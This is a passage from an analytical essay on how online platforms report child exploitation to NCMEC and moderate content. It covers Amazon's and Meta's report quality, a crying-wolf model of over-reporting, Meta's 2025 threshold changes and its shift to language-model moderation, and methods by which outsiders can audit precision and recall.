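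NCMEC can't simply tell platforms what to send, because another appeals court ruled in 2016 that it counts as part of the government under the constitutional limits on searches. If NCMEC directed platforms' searches, courts might treat the platforms as government agents too and exclude the evidence they found. The Stanford researchers therefore suggested that a different organization publish a guide to the most useful report fields.

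### Reports that NCMEC calls informational

NCMEC sorts reports into referrals, which contain enough information for the police to consider investigating, and informational reports. A report is informational if it has no apparent connection with child exploitation, if it has too little information to show which police force should receive it, or if it contains a widely shared image that the sender seems to have passed on without malice. Some police forces choose not to receive informational reports.

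| Year | Informational reports | Share of all reports |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 11 million | 37% |
| 2022 | 15 million | 51% |
| 2023 | 18 million | 50% |
| 2024 | 4.6 million | 22% |

Most of the 2024 fall in reports, from 36.2 million to 20.5 million, came from a change in counting. In March that year, Meta began to bundle reports about the same viral image into a smaller number of reports that still list every user and incident. Souras, also of NCMEC, told Congress that the organization had expected a drop for this reason. NCMEC estimates that 46% of incidents in 2024 would have been informational without bundling. Bundling saves officers' time but doesn't make the remaining reports more detailed.

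Reports with the least information became more common. NCMEC could not tell where the offence had happened in about 4% of all reports from 2021 to 2023, more than 8% of industry reports in 2024 and more than 10% in 2025.

NCMEC received 21.3 million reports in 2025. It counted more than 18.8 million referrals and more than 4.5 million informational reports, so around a fifth were informational. These counts add up to more than the total received, apparently because NCMEC counts a report once for each jurisdiction that might need it, a practice it describes in a note on its data. It also flagged just over 53,000 reports, about one in 400, to the police as needing urgent action, in some cases because a child was in immediate danger.

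### Amazon's million reports

Amazon may have sent about half of the reports without a location in 2025. It scanned public web data for known abuse images before training AI models on the data, and sent NCMEC 1,098,047 reports of possible matches. None contained anything the police could act on. After people reviewed the matches, Amazon (2026) told the Senate Judiciary Committee's chairman, Chuck Grassley, that 99.6% were false positives. It confirmed 4,376 and retracted the rest.

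According to Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*, Amazon had earlier said that it deliberately used an "over-inclusive threshold". That was sensible for cleaning training data, because dropping a harmless picture from a huge dataset does almost no harm, while leaving in an abuse image is serious. But the company then used the same threshold to decide what to report, where the tradeoff is different. It reported about 250 other images for every real abuse image.

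The reports also distorted public statistics, making up 1.1 million of the 1.5 million reports that NCMEC linked to generative AI in 2025. Techdirt's *Six Months Of ‘AI CSAM Crisis’ Headlines Were Based On Misleading Data* argues that journalists took earlier figures as evidence of a surge in AI-generated abuse images, when most of the reports concerned material found while checking training data.

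### "Junk" tips from Meta

In February 2026, the court in New Mexico's child-safety lawsuit against Meta heard testimony that many of the company's tips were "junk". That word could cover false alarms, duplicates, or real crimes reported with too little detail to investigate, and testimony in a lawsuit doesn't show how common each kind is. NCMEC gave more detail in a letter to Grassley the next month. Meta had sent nearly 11 million reports in 2025, about half the total, and NCMEC found quality problems with nearly 1.2 million about enticement and trafficking. Police could not pursue many of these. NCMEC also complained about duplicates, violent content unrelated to children, and mistakes by software that guesses whether a user is lying about their age.

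Meta (2026) replied in May that it reports more than its peers because it invests more in detection. In the last quarter of 2025, it sent over 2.6 million reports, more than 2 million about images and videos and over 660,000 about inappropriate interactions with children. It said it had fixed the faults that caused the duplicates and the unrelated violent content, and had made more than 100 technical improvements since May 2024. It attributed the surge in enticement reports partly to the 2024 law that made them compulsory.

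Meta also blamed NCMEC for part of the problem. The two had agreed on a category for less serious sexual messages, which NCMEC was supposed to keep out of the task forces' queues. In January 2026, Meta discovered that a coding error at NCMEC was sending them there anyway. Fixing the error cut Meta's reports reaching the task forces by about 45%, not counting reports about abuse images. If that figure is right, Meta had already marked much of what officers called junk as less urgent.

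The reply about the age software is less reassuring. Meta reported some conversations because its model predicted that a user who claimed to be an adult was a child. Police officers told the company that the reports didn't explain the prediction well enough to persuade a judge to authorize a request for records. Investigators need the evidence behind a prediction, even though the prediction alone may be enough to limit an account. Since March 2025, Meta has described the technology in its reports and included at least 30 messages in text-based reports.

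Other companies' reports had different faults. The share of Grindr's reports with any location information fell from 35% in 2024 to 4% in 2025. TikTok routinely reported content that had nothing to do with child exploitation. More than 90% of X.AI's reports were at first unusable, but it later resubmitted them with more information.

By August 2026, NCMEC had told Grassley that all eight companies he questioned had significantly improved their reports. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley’s Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results* (2026) lists the changes, such as Amazon's decision to have people confirm matches before reporting them. The list contains no new figures for how many reports police can use, so the size of the improvement is unclear.

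### Takáts's model of crying wolf

Banks have a similar duty to report customers who may be laundering money. In *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"*, Takáts (2011) models how fines can make such reports less useful. The bank monitors each transfer and gets a signal that the transfer is suspicious or ordinary. It can file a report or stay silent, but it can't pass on everything it knows. The authority uses the reports to choose what to investigate, and fines the bank only when it uncovers laundering that the bank didn't report.

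In an example of the model with invented figures, 100 of 1,000 transfers are laundering, and the bank's signal is right 90% of the time. The bank therefore sees 180 transfers as suspicious, half of them laundering. Of the 820 that look ordinary, 10 are laundering. Watching a transfer costs the bank $27, filing a report costs $100, and the authority investigates 2% of unreported transfers.

The bank's behaviour changes as the fine rises:

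- If the fine is below $25,000, careful reporting costs the bank more than it saves in fines. Watching every transfer and reporting the suspicious ones costs an average of $45 per transfer ($27 + 0.18 × $100). The fine this avoids is 0.09 × 0.02 × the fine, which reaches $45 at $25,000.
- Between $25,000 and $410,000, the bank watches and reports the 180 suspicious transfers.
- Above $410,000, the bank reports everything. Even an ordinary-looking transfer has a 10 in 820 chance of being laundering. Multiplied by 2% and by $410,000, that is an expected fine of $100, the price of a report.

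| Per 1,000 transfers | Fine between $25,000 and $410,000 | Fine above $410,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | 180 | 1,000 |
| Share of reports that are laundering | 50% | 10% |
| Investigations | 164 | 164 |
| Cases of laundering found | 74 | 16 |

In both columns, the authority has the same resources and chooses its investigations as well as it can. When the bank reports selectively, the authority investigates 82% of the reports and finds most of the laundering. When the bank reports everything, the reports don't help the authority identify laundering, so it can do no better than pick transfers at random.

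Cheaper reports make the problem worse. If automation cut the cost of a report from $100 to $1, a bank that monitored its transfers would report all of them at any fine above $4,100. But the bank would monitor them only if the fine were at least about $14,000, so no fine would produce useful reports. In a 2006 working paper, Takáts therefore proposes lowering fines and charging banks a fee for each report. The authorities could return the fees to the industry as a whole.

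The same paper finds American data consistent with the model. Banks' annual reports of suspicious activity grew by about 20,000 a year between 1997 and 2000 and by about 45,000 a year between 2001 and 2004, as fines rose. Prosecutions for money laundering peaked in 1999 and then declined, though many other things affect prosecutions. Pressure on banks does not always dilute their reports. Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019) found in *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* that inspections in Italy led banks to report more, and that the increase was not limited to low-quality reports.

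### Where the comparison holds and where it fails

The CyberTipline resembles the model in several ways. The law punishes companies for failing to report but not for sending useless reports, automation has made reports easy to produce, and each useless report makes useful ones harder to find. Some police forces ignore informational reports, much as the authority in the model learns to ignore the bank's reports.

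But fines probably matter less here than in Takáts's model. The maximum fine of $850,000 is tiny for a company of Meta's size, and it applies only to deliberate failures. Low costs and the wish to be seen reporting seem more likely causes of low-quality reports, so reducing the fines would probably achieve little. The model also leaves out benefits of the duty to report. NCMEC adds confirmed images to a list that 78 companies use to find copies, so a report can help even if nobody is arrested.

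Reports of child sex trafficking rose from 8,480 in 2023 to 105,877 in 2025, and Shehan credits the new legal duty with revealing more of the problem. That is plausible, but the number of reports does not measure the number of children trafficked. Platforms and the public sent about 1.5 million reports of enticement and trafficking in 2025, including the 1.2 million from Meta that NCMEC criticized.

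The bank in the model can report only yes or no, but a platform can include details such as where an upload came from and what the suspect wrote. Improving reports is therefore a more promising remedy than reducing their number.

The strongest reason for caution about the comparison is the harm of missing an abused child. In February 2026, NCMEC received images of an abused infant, worked out from the files' metadata that they probably came from a home in Louisiana, and alerted police there. Within five hours, police had identified the child and arrested the offender. If missing such a case is 10,000 times as bad as sending a useless report, the cost rule sets the reporting threshold at about 0.0001.

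That calculation assumes that the police have time to read every report. Suppose, with invented figures, that a task force can investigate 100 reports a week and receives exactly 100, of which four lead to a child in danger. A platform then lowers its threshold and sends 900 more, of which three lead to a child in danger, making seven among 1,000. If the platform doesn't mark the extra reports and officers can't otherwise tell them apart, picking 100 at random will lead them to an average of 0.7 children a week instead of four.

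If the platform marks the 900 as less certain, officers can investigate the original 100 first and still find four. They can turn to the others when they have time.

### Thresholds and the content of a report

A platform can't lawfully solve this problem by failing to report abuse it knows of. It can, however, decide whether to report a file separately from setting the score at which software removes or hides it. Unless a file matches an image that people have already confirmed as abuse, a trained reviewer should look at it before the platform reports it. The review confirms whether the file shows abuse, and it also lets police open the file without a warrant. Because this work is hard on reviewers, platforms should limit their repeated exposure to images that people have already checked.

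The Stanford researchers and NCMEC broadly agree on what a useful report contains:

- the user's name, email address and phone number, if the platform has them
- the internet address and port number the user connected from, with the time of each connection
- the file itself, and whether a person at the platform has viewed it
- enough of the conversation to show what happened
- anything that helps to identify or locate the child

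A platform should also mark memes and urgent cases, and explain any prediction on which the report relies.

Some companies and privacy advocates object to sending this much personal information without a court order. Their objection is strongest when precision is low. If Amazon's reports had contained names and addresses, the company would have given the police the details of many innocent people. A platform therefore needs higher precision when its reports contain more personal information, and it should check a random sample of them to measure this.

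A company judged only on the precision of its reports would be rewarded for reporting only the easiest cases. NCMEC criticized Roblox for sending very few reports about groups that push children into harming themselves, compared with the number the public sent about the same problem on its platform. Roblox has since told the Senate that it is changing its reporting threshold to send fewer unusable reports and will label cases involving these groups, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Holds Big Tech’s Feet to the Fire*. To see whether the new threshold also screens out real cases, Roblox could check how many of the public's reports about its platform involve cases its own systems had already found.

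## What happened when Meta raised its thresholds

Roblox's change of threshold is too recent to judge. Meta raised its thresholds for removing posts in January 2025, choosing to miss more violations in return for fewer wrongful removals. It has published figures on Facebook and Instagram since then, so outsiders can track the results.

### What Meta changed

In a speech that January, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said the company's filters had scanned for violations of every rule and had taken down a lot of content by mistake. Meta would now focus them on illegal content and severe violations, and would act on lesser violations only after someone reported them. It would also require the filters to have much higher confidence before removing a post. He called this a tradeoff and said Meta would "catch less bad stuff".

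According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), the company was removing millions of posts a day in December 2024, before it raised its thresholds, and one or two of every ten removals may have been mistakes, not counting its responses to large spam attacks. The table lists the steps Meta described and the effect one would expect from each.

| Step | Wrongful removals | Misses |
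|---|---|---|
| Require a higher score before automatic removal | Fewer | More |
| Switch off automated systems that made too many mistakes | Fewer | More, until Meta repairs them |
| Require several layers of review in some cases | Fewer | More, if any layer can stop a removal |
| Wait for a user's report of a less severe violation | Fewer | More, especially where nobody reports |
| Give the remaining models more signals to work with | Fewer | The same or fewer |

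Meta didn't say how far it raised its thresholds. Under the cost rule, a platform that raises its threshold from 0.8 to 0.95, for example, goes from treating a wrongful removal as 4 times as bad as a miss to treating it as 19 times as bad.

Meta kept searching for terrorism, child exploitation, drugs and fraud, which are mostly illegal, but relaxed its search for harms like insults and bullying, which are often legal. It continued to hide bullying from teenagers without waiting for a report. A regulator who checks only for illegal content might notice little difference. Adults who receive insults now have to report them, and nobody will report insults in a group whose members all enjoy them.

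### Fewer mistakes, and what the figures count

Meta reported these results over the next 18 months:

- Mistakes in the United States fell by half between the last quarter of 2024 and the end of the first quarter of 2025.
- By the second quarter of 2025, they had fallen by more than 75% on a weekly basis, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025).
- In the third quarter, Meta published its first worldwide precision figures, which were above 90% for Facebook and above 87% for Instagram.
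- In the last quarter, a bug more than doubled the number of wrongful removals for what Meta called a very brief period.
- At the end of the first half of 2026, precision averaged about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram.

A moderation system can make fewer mistakes without becoming more accurate. If a platform removes a million posts, 150,000 of them wrongly, and then switches off half its filters at random, it will make 75,000 mistakes, but its precision will still be 85%. Social Media Today raised this problem with Meta's figures for the second quarter of 2025, pointing out that less enforcement inevitably brings fewer mistakes.

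Meta has no comparable precision figure from before the change, so precision can't be used to answer the objection. The estimate for December 2024 implies a precision of 80% to 90%, but it leaves out large spam attacks, while the later worldwide figures appear to include spam. Part of the apparent improvement may therefore come from a difference in what Meta counted. The later rise on Instagram, from above 87% to about 92%, is more informative because Meta seems to have used the same method both times.

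Wrongful removals still affect many people. Nightingale's *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'* reports over 36.5 million on Facebook and over 16.2 million on Instagram in the third quarter of 2025, or about 570,000 a day. If the later bug doubled that rate on both platforms for a week, it caused about four million extra wrongful removals, but it would have raised the total for the quarter by only about 8%, which is easy to miss in a quarterly average.

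Meta's *False Positive Volume* (2025) explains how the company calculates such totals. For each type of violation, Meta estimates precision and multiplies the error rate by the number of removals, then adds up the results. It doesn't apply the overall precision to every type because that figure is dominated by spam. Facebook acts on hundreds of millions of pieces of spam a quarter, but on fewer than 10 million posts for violence and incitement.

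Overall precision is a poor guide to the accuracy of threat removals because spam removals far outnumber them. If 92% of 350 million spam removals and 60% of 8 million violence removals were correct (both rates are invented), overall precision would be 91.3%. Raising the precision of violence removals to 90% would increase the overall figure only to 92.0%. Meta evidently has estimates for the separate types, but its public page on hateful conduct, for example, lists prevalence, removals, the proactive rate, appeals and restored posts, and does not include precision.

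Meta's samples also have gaps. Meta says in *Precision* (2025) that it may have two people label a post and a third settle any disagreement. It says the measurement covers "the majority" of its enforcement actions, so the errors in the rest are unknown.

### More graphic content and fewer removals

Meta said that prevalence stayed broadly stable after the change. The clearest exception was violent and graphic content on Facebook.

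| Period | Share of Facebook views | Meta's explanation for the change |
|---|---|---|
| October to December 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | |
| January to March 2025 | About 0.09% | People shared more of it, and Meta was reducing mistakes |
| April to June 2025 | Rose again | Meta's changes to reduce mistakes |
| July to September 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Largely new reviewer training and workflows, which changed the labels |
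| October to December 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Meta adjusted its detection technology |
| April to June 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |

The share tripled in 18 months. Meta called the first rise small, and it was only two or three extra views in every 10,000, but that is an increase of between 30% and 50%. Meta twice blamed its own efforts to reduce mistakes. It had nothing to gain from admitting this, so the admission is good evidence that the tradeoff was real for this kind of content. The relabelling in the third quarter of 2025 makes it impossible to say how much of the whole rise the higher thresholds caused.

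Other categories moved less:

- Bullying and harassment on Facebook rose from 0.06–0.07% of views to 0.07–0.08% in the first quarter of 2025, which Meta attributed to a spike in sharing in March. It rose again in the third quarter, when Meta changed its labelling.
- Nudity appeared to rise on both platforms during 2025, which Meta put down wholly or largely to the changes in measurement described earlier. It later fell on Facebook.
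- Violent and graphic content on Instagram rose from 0.09–0.10% at the end of 2025 to 0.14–0.15% by mid-2026, which Meta also attributed to real-world events.

Meanwhile, removals dropped sharply. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* reports that Facebook acted on 3.4 million pieces of hateful content in the first quarter of 2025, the fewest since 2018. Actions against spam fell from 730 million to 366 million, and removals of fake accounts fell from 1.4 billion to 1 billion. Appeals and restored posts also fell, which would happen if Meta made fewer mistakes, but also if it removed less content.

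Software still finds most of what Meta removes in the areas where the company said it would keep searching. The New Indian Express' *5.3 million child exploitation content pieces acted on in India* (2026) reports that Meta acted on 33.2 million pieces of child sexual exploitation content worldwide in the first half of 2026 and found more than 97% of them before anyone complained. Like any proactive rate, that figure excludes content that nobody found.

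### Thresholds, rules and labels changed together

Hateful content is the hardest category to interpret. Facebook removed far less of it, yet Meta didn't list it among the categories whose prevalence had changed. One explanation is that many of the earlier removals were mistakes or involved posts that few people saw. Another, from SMEX (2025), a digital rights organization in Beirut, is that Meta changed what it counts as hate speech when it changed its enforcement, so the reported figures probably don't reflect what is happening on its platforms.

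A hypothetical example shows how large the effect could be. Users post 1,000 hateful posts a day, and the platform removes 500. The platform then narrows its rules so that 400 of the 1,000 no longer count as hateful, and raises its threshold so that it removes only 100 of the other 600. It still leaves up 500 posts that break its rules, so prevalence hasn't changed if the posts attract equal numbers of views. But users now see 900 posts a day that the old rules counted as hateful, up from 500.

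Meta's higher thresholds raise prevalence, its narrower rules lower it, and better-trained labellers usually raise it. A stable figure may therefore mean that little changed or that large changes cancelled out. The published data indicate that Meta removed much less content and, by its own estimate, made far fewer wrongful removals in the United States. They don't show how many more harmful posts Meta missed, because the company hasn't published a worldwide estimate of recall.

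An outside comparison can avoid one of these problems by applying a single definition throughout. *Meta's lax community standards have led to increased harassment* (Hutchinson, 2026) describes the Center for Countering Digital Hate's study of almost 8 million Facebook comments addressed to members of the US Congress, from before and after the change. The group found that abuse had tripled, and stated in its own headline that violent threats had quadrupled. If the figure for threats is right, it is awkward for Meta, since most people would call a threat of violence severe.

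The study doesn't show whether Facebook removed less abuse or people wrote more of it. A new administration took office in the same month as Meta's announcement, and political anger may have risen for reasons unrelated to moderation. Applying the same method to a platform that didn't change its thresholds would help separate the two explanations. The group also campaigns for stricter moderation.

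Meta could measure more directly how many harmful posts the change has left up and how many harmless ones it has spared, with a technique it already uses. Before it launches a new automated system, it runs the system in the background to record what it would have removed, and people check a sample of those decisions. Meta could run its old filters the same way and have people label, under both the old rules and the new ones, a random sample of the posts that only the old filters would have removed.

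### Why Meta's EU figures look better

Meta seems more accurate in its reports to the EU than in its worldwide figures. Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) gives an "automation overturn rate", the share of automatic actions that Meta later reversed, of 4.1% for Facebook and Instagram together in the first half of 2025. A few months later, Meta's worldwide precision implied that about 10% of its removals were mistakes.

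The two rates measure different things. Meta's worldwide figure comes from people rechecking a sample of removals, while the overturn rate, like the appeal figures discussed earlier, leaves out mistakes that nobody corrected. Meta calls the overturn rate only a "directionally approximate" indicator.

In the same report, the overturn rate for ordinary Facebook posts ranges from 5.9% in Slovenian to 24.7% in Maltese, with 10.7% in English, 18.5% in German and 23.1% in Italian. All 24 languages are above the 4.1% average, so that average must include something besides ordinary posts, most likely closed accounts. In those six months, Facebook's software closed about 105 million accounts in the EU and removed 19 million ordinary posts. The number of accounts Facebook restored was less than 1% of the number it closed.

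Under the EU's new templates, Facebook reported 96% precision and Instagram 97% for the second half of 2025, well above the worldwide figures for the third quarter. These figures cover only automated moderation in the EU, while the worldwide figures also include decisions by human reviewers.

Human decisions probably can't explain the whole gap. In the first half of 2025, software made about 81% of Facebook's removals of ordinary posts in the EU. If it made the same share worldwide and was right 96% of the time, human reviewers would have had to be right only about 64% of the time to bring the overall figure down to 90%. That is very low for trained staff, though not impossible, because people handle the harder cases. They made 85% of the EU removals for bullying and 89% of those for violence and incitement, but fewer than 1% of those for spam. The gap may also exist because Meta's software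 is less accurate outside the EU, or because the 96% and 90% figures rest on different samples.

### Replacing reviewers with language models

Meta has since begun replacing its older models and many of its reviewers with large language models, which could change its moderation errors far more than the new thresholds did.

Meta reported in May 2025 that it had begun testing language models trained on its rules, and that they were outperforming people in some policy areas. It also used the models to remove posts from the review queue when they classified the posts as non-violating with high confidence. This gave reviewers more time for likelier violations, but if a model wrongly clears a veiled threat this way, no reviewer sees the post.

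Meta (2026) announced in March 2026 that it would extend more advanced systems across its apps over the next few years and rely less on outside companies for reviewing. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) names Accenture as one of the firms that have supplied human moderators. Meta gave these early test results:

- The systems stopped 5,000 attempts a day to steal login details that no review team had caught.
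- They found twice as much adult sexual solicitation as review teams did, with over 60% fewer mistakes.
- They helped to cut users' reports of accounts impersonating the most impersonated celebrities by more than 80%.
- One system reduced views of adverts with scams and other serious violations by 7%.

The last two results come closest to measuring protection, because they concern what users saw or complained about. The 7% is modest. The figure of 5,000 attempts a day is not very informative without an estimate of how many got through.

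According to Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), the company compares each AI system's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers, and puts the system in charge only once it has consistently beaten existing methods in every test. Meta says the new systems cover languages spoken by 98% of people online, compared with about 80 languages before. People still write the rules, make final decisions on appeals against disabled accounts and handle reports to the police.

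Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*, reports that AI was doing half of Meta's content review by June 2026. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, citing the Financial Times, reports more narrowly that Meta planned for language models to handle more than 90% of review requests for some types of content by the end of the year. The newspaper reported that this would save billions of dollars a year. Meta disputed that cost was the motive and pointed to quality, saying that in its tests since March, language models had made 13% fewer mistakes than people and found 10% more violations.

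These gains are far smaller than the ones Meta advertised in March. If solicitation improved by 60% and the average improvement was 13%, other areas must have improved by less than 13% on average, and some may have got worse. The average gains are still useful. If reviewers found 700 of 1,000 violating posts and removed 80 harmless ones, a system with Meta's average gains would find 770 and remove 70 harmless ones.

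### What employees say

However, one Meta insider quoted by The Decoder said that the models still removed harmless posts or quietly hid them, and that there was too little oversight for such a rapid change. heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026) reports that internal critics say Meta lacks adequate measures of the models' performance. Meta rejects this. The company trained the models partly on reviewers' past decisions in appeals, so the models may have learned some of the reviewers' mistakes.

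In November 2026, other employees spoke to the Guardian. According to bdnews24's *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026), they complained that the systems struggle with nuance, especially outside English, and quickly remove legitimate posts, and that the people affected have few ways to appeal. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Dupré, 2026) reports that some teams have half their former staff, and that one employee tried to contact certain teams about a problem and found that Meta had disbanded them.

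The monitoring group Repro Uncensored recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in all of 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026. Some employees also suggested that opaque AI systems could hide contentious political decisions. Meta called claims of political bias baseless, repeated the 13% and 10% figures and said users could appeal.

Neither side's evidence is strong. The employees are anonymous, they see the cases that go wrong, and some may fear for their jobs. Repro Uncensored counts only the takedowns it learns about, so its count can rise just because the group becomes better known. Meta has published averages without saying how many posts it tested, in which languages, or who decided the right answers. Its worldwide precision held steady on Facebook and rose on Instagram while the models were taking over, which is evidence against a general collapse, but spam dominates that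 figure.

Both accounts could also be true. If 80% of the reviewers' mistakes were in English, and the new systems made 25% fewer mistakes in English but 35% more in other languages, total mistakes would fall by exactly 13%. The total also depends on the number of decisions. A system that makes 13% fewer mistakes per decision but makes twice as many decisions will make 74% more mistakes in total.

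### What would settle the dispute

Meta could test the employees' claim by having the new systems and its reviewers independently judge the same random posts in each language. Fluent speakers from outside the company would then decide which judgments were right. The test would need about 1,300 removals by the systems and 1,300 by the reviewers in each language to distinguish a 10% error rate among removals from 13.5%, the increase imagined above. Covering the 24 official EU languages would require checking about 62,000 removals, which is affordable for a company that used to remove millions of posts a day. Measuring missed violations would take more labels, but stratified sampling would limit the number.

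If the new systems matched or beat the reviewers in nearly every language, and on threats and bullying as well as scams, the failures the employees described would probably be real but unrepresentative. If the gains came mostly from English, or from spam and nudity, Meta would have reason to keep human reviewers for other languages and kinds of content.

The EU reports for the second half of 2026, due by the end of February 2027, will still provide some evidence. They can be compared with the reports for the second half of 2025, which give Facebook's and Instagram's automated precision in all 24 languages before the March announcement. The comparison could mislead, though, because language models now decide many borderline posts that people used to judge, and those decisions will count as automated for the first time. Automated precision could therefore fall even if the models are as accurate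 on those posts as the reviewers were. Meta can prevent that confusion by reporting separate precision and recall figures for the posts it has moved from people to AI.

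## Judging from outside whether a system protects users

Meta's next EU reports will contain 24 automated precision figures for Facebook and 24 for Instagram, but a precision figure can't show whether people in Italy receive fewer threats than before. A regulator, auditor or researcher who wants to know that usually can't run the platform's models or read the posts those models left up. Outsiders can still ask for documents, run their own tests and study how often the platform has reversed its own decisions. Following the order below helps, because each answer affects how to interpret the figures that follow.

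### The purpose and the label standard

The DSA already requires platforms to publish the purposes of their automated moderation. An outsider should also ask, for each action the model can trigger, whether the platform tries harder to avoid false positives or false negatives, and what share of wrong decisions it will tolerate. If a platform answers only with its number of removals, it probably manages its staff by that number too.

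Next, an outside reviewer can ask for every version of the label standard that the platform used during the period. The public rules are not enough, because two teams can apply the same sentence about threats very differently. Hard cases, such as the reply about the councillor's brakes and the mother's post that quotes a slur, quickly reveal the standard.

The first DSA audits made some of the platforms' internal definitions public. Holznagel (2025) found in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* that Facebook counts a decision on a complaint as timely if it takes no more than 72 hours. Facebook's penalties for users who often post obviously illegal content start with a 24-hour block at seven violations in a year, which Holznagel thinks is surprisingly lenient. Readers need to know this threshold to judge Facebook's claim to act against repeat offenders.

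### Recall on borderline cases

In the invented example with two thresholds, the high threshold had a recall of 73% but caught only 5% of veiled threats. An outsider who saw only the overall figure would miss the failure that matters most. The platform should report recall separately for blatant and borderline cases, for each kind of harm and each language, along with the number of posts it labelled and where it looked for misses. It should also define "borderline" before measuring, for example as any post on which trained labellers first disagreed. Otherwise, it can decide afterwards that the posts it missed weren't borderline.

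Error rates can differ greatly between languages. *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay* (York and McSherry, 2026), written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, cites leaked Meta documents on software for detecting terrorist content. The software wrongly deleted nonviolent Arabic posts 77% of the time, which probably means that 77% of the Arabic posts it deleted were harmless. A worldwide average would not show such a high error rate in one language.

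If a platform has no recall figure for borderline cases, it can't have used one to set its thresholds.

### Removals beside prevalence

Counts become more useful next to an estimate of how much violating content users still see. The table lists some explanations for each combination.

| Removals | Share of views that are violating | Possible explanations | What to ask next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | Down | Better detection, or a narrower label standard | Did the same rules and labellers produce both prevalence figures? |
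| Up | Unchanged | Few people saw the extra posts, or new ones replaced them | How many views had the removed posts received? |
| Down | Unchanged | Fewer wrongful removals, or a narrower rule that hides extra misses | What would the old rules and thresholds have removed? |
| Down | Up | More misses, or better labellers who recognize more violations | What do the old and new labellers make of the same sample? |

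Facebook's figures for hateful content after January 2025 fit a pattern of fewer removals and unchanged prevalence. Meta had changed its rules and its thresholds at the same time.

Platforms publish some counts without a total to compare them with. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) reports that TikTok labelled 75.7 million videos as AI-generated in the year to March 2026, about 70% of them automatically. Scott and Jahangir could not tell whether that was all the AI-generated video on the platform. The labelled videos would be nearly all of it if TikTok carried 80 million such videos, but less than a tenth if it carried 800 million.

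### Planted and independently collected posts

An outsider can test a system without relying on the platform's figures by sending posts whose correct labels are already known. For example, a regulator's staff could write 200 veiled threats and 200 harmless lookalikes, such as song lyrics and quotes from victims, and send them to consenting volunteers. If the system catches 80 of the threats, its measured recall is 40%, and the true figure probably lies between 33% and 47%. The lookalikes are needed to detect wrongful removals, because a system that removed everything would catch every threat.

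The result applies fully only to posts like the planted ones. The test accounts are new, with no history and few followers, and many models use such signals. Staff may also write cruder threats than real abusers do, or a platform may recognize the test accounts. Testers need new posts each time, since a platform could train its model on posts it has already seen.

Testers can also report posts and see how the platform responds. Holznagel notes that testers did this under Germany's NetzDG, with enough notices to measure the responses. Auditors apparently did nothing comparable in the first round under the DSA.

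Real posts avoid some of these problems, and outsiders can check how many hateful ones disappear, as Tonneau and colleagues did on Twitter. But they can't tell whether the platform removed a post or the user deleted it. The platform has that information, and an EU rule in force since October 2025 lets approved researchers request internal data on content moderation, according to KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026).

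### What successful appeals prove

Reversals on appeal can show the minimum share of a platform's removals that were wrong, but not the actual share, because people who appeal are not a random sample. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, 2026) uses this minimum to check a platform's error budget. If a platform restores 47,000 posts after appeals because it had judged them wrongly, it made at least 47,000 wrongful removals. When fewer of the wronged authors appeal, the minimum falls further below the true number, but it remains valid.

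Suppose the platform made a million automated removals after declaring that no more than 3%, or 30,000, would be wrong. If it has already admitted to 47,000 wrongful removals, or 4.7%, outsiders can tell that it missed its target without sampling or relabeling any posts.

The platform might reply that some of the reversals were themselves mistakes, and that those posts did break the rules. Let D be the number of removals, R the number of reversals, b the error budget and ε the share of reversals that were mistaken. The finding stands as long as

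(1 − ε) × R / D > b

which is the same as ε < 1 − b × D / R. With these figures, the limit is 1 − 30,000 / 47,000, or 36.2%. To escape the finding, the platform would have to argue that it should have rejected more than 36.2% of the appeals it granted.

The check also works before all the reversals have arrived, because their number can only grow. A platform on course for 47,000 reversals passes 30,000 when about 64% of them have arrived, and one on course for 150,000 passes it when 20% have.

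The calculation works only if both numbers describe the same decisions. If some of the reversals are of posts removed the month before or by a different system, the check can indicate a failure that didn't happen. Agarwal and colleagues consider such a mismatch the most likely cause of an alarm and would investigate it first. The person deciding the appeal must also apply the same rule to the same evidence as the system did. A platform that restores a post because the author supplied new context, or because it restores all doubtful posts, hasn't admitted an error.

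Meta's EU figures for the first half of 2025 illustrate what the check could do. Facebook later reversed 23.1% of its automatic removals of ordinary posts in Italian. If it had declared an error budget of 10% for those removals, it would have exceeded that budget unless more than 57% of the reversals were mistaken. Facebook had declared no budget, and Meta calls the reversal rate approximate, so the example doesn't show a broken promise.

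Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison work at Meta, which would be subject to any rule based on their idea. Their arithmetic is correct regardless, but they report no data, so outsiders don't know how often a platform's reversals would exceed a reasonable budget, and the check may rarely find anything.

### A ceiling on recall

User reports can do for misses what appeals do for wrongful removals. If a user reports a post that the platform had left up, and the platform then removes it under the same rule and on the same evidence, the platform has admitted a miss. With T correct removals and C confirmed misses,

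recall ≤ T / (T + C)

Suppose the platform has confirmed 140,000 misses. Even if all its million removals were correct, its recall can't be higher than 1,000,000 / 1,140,000, or 87.7%. Excluding the 47,000 reversed removals lowers that maximum to 87.2%. If the platform promised 95% recall, it has fallen short, however few users report what they see. Confirmed misses above about 5.3% of removals are enough to show that a platform has fallen short of a 95% target.

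As with appeals, some of the later removals may be mistaken, so a careful calculation reduces C to allow for this. T must also include violating posts removed by every route, which is harder to ensure. If a separate team removes threats and T omits those removals, the ceiling comes out too low and the platform looks worse than it is.

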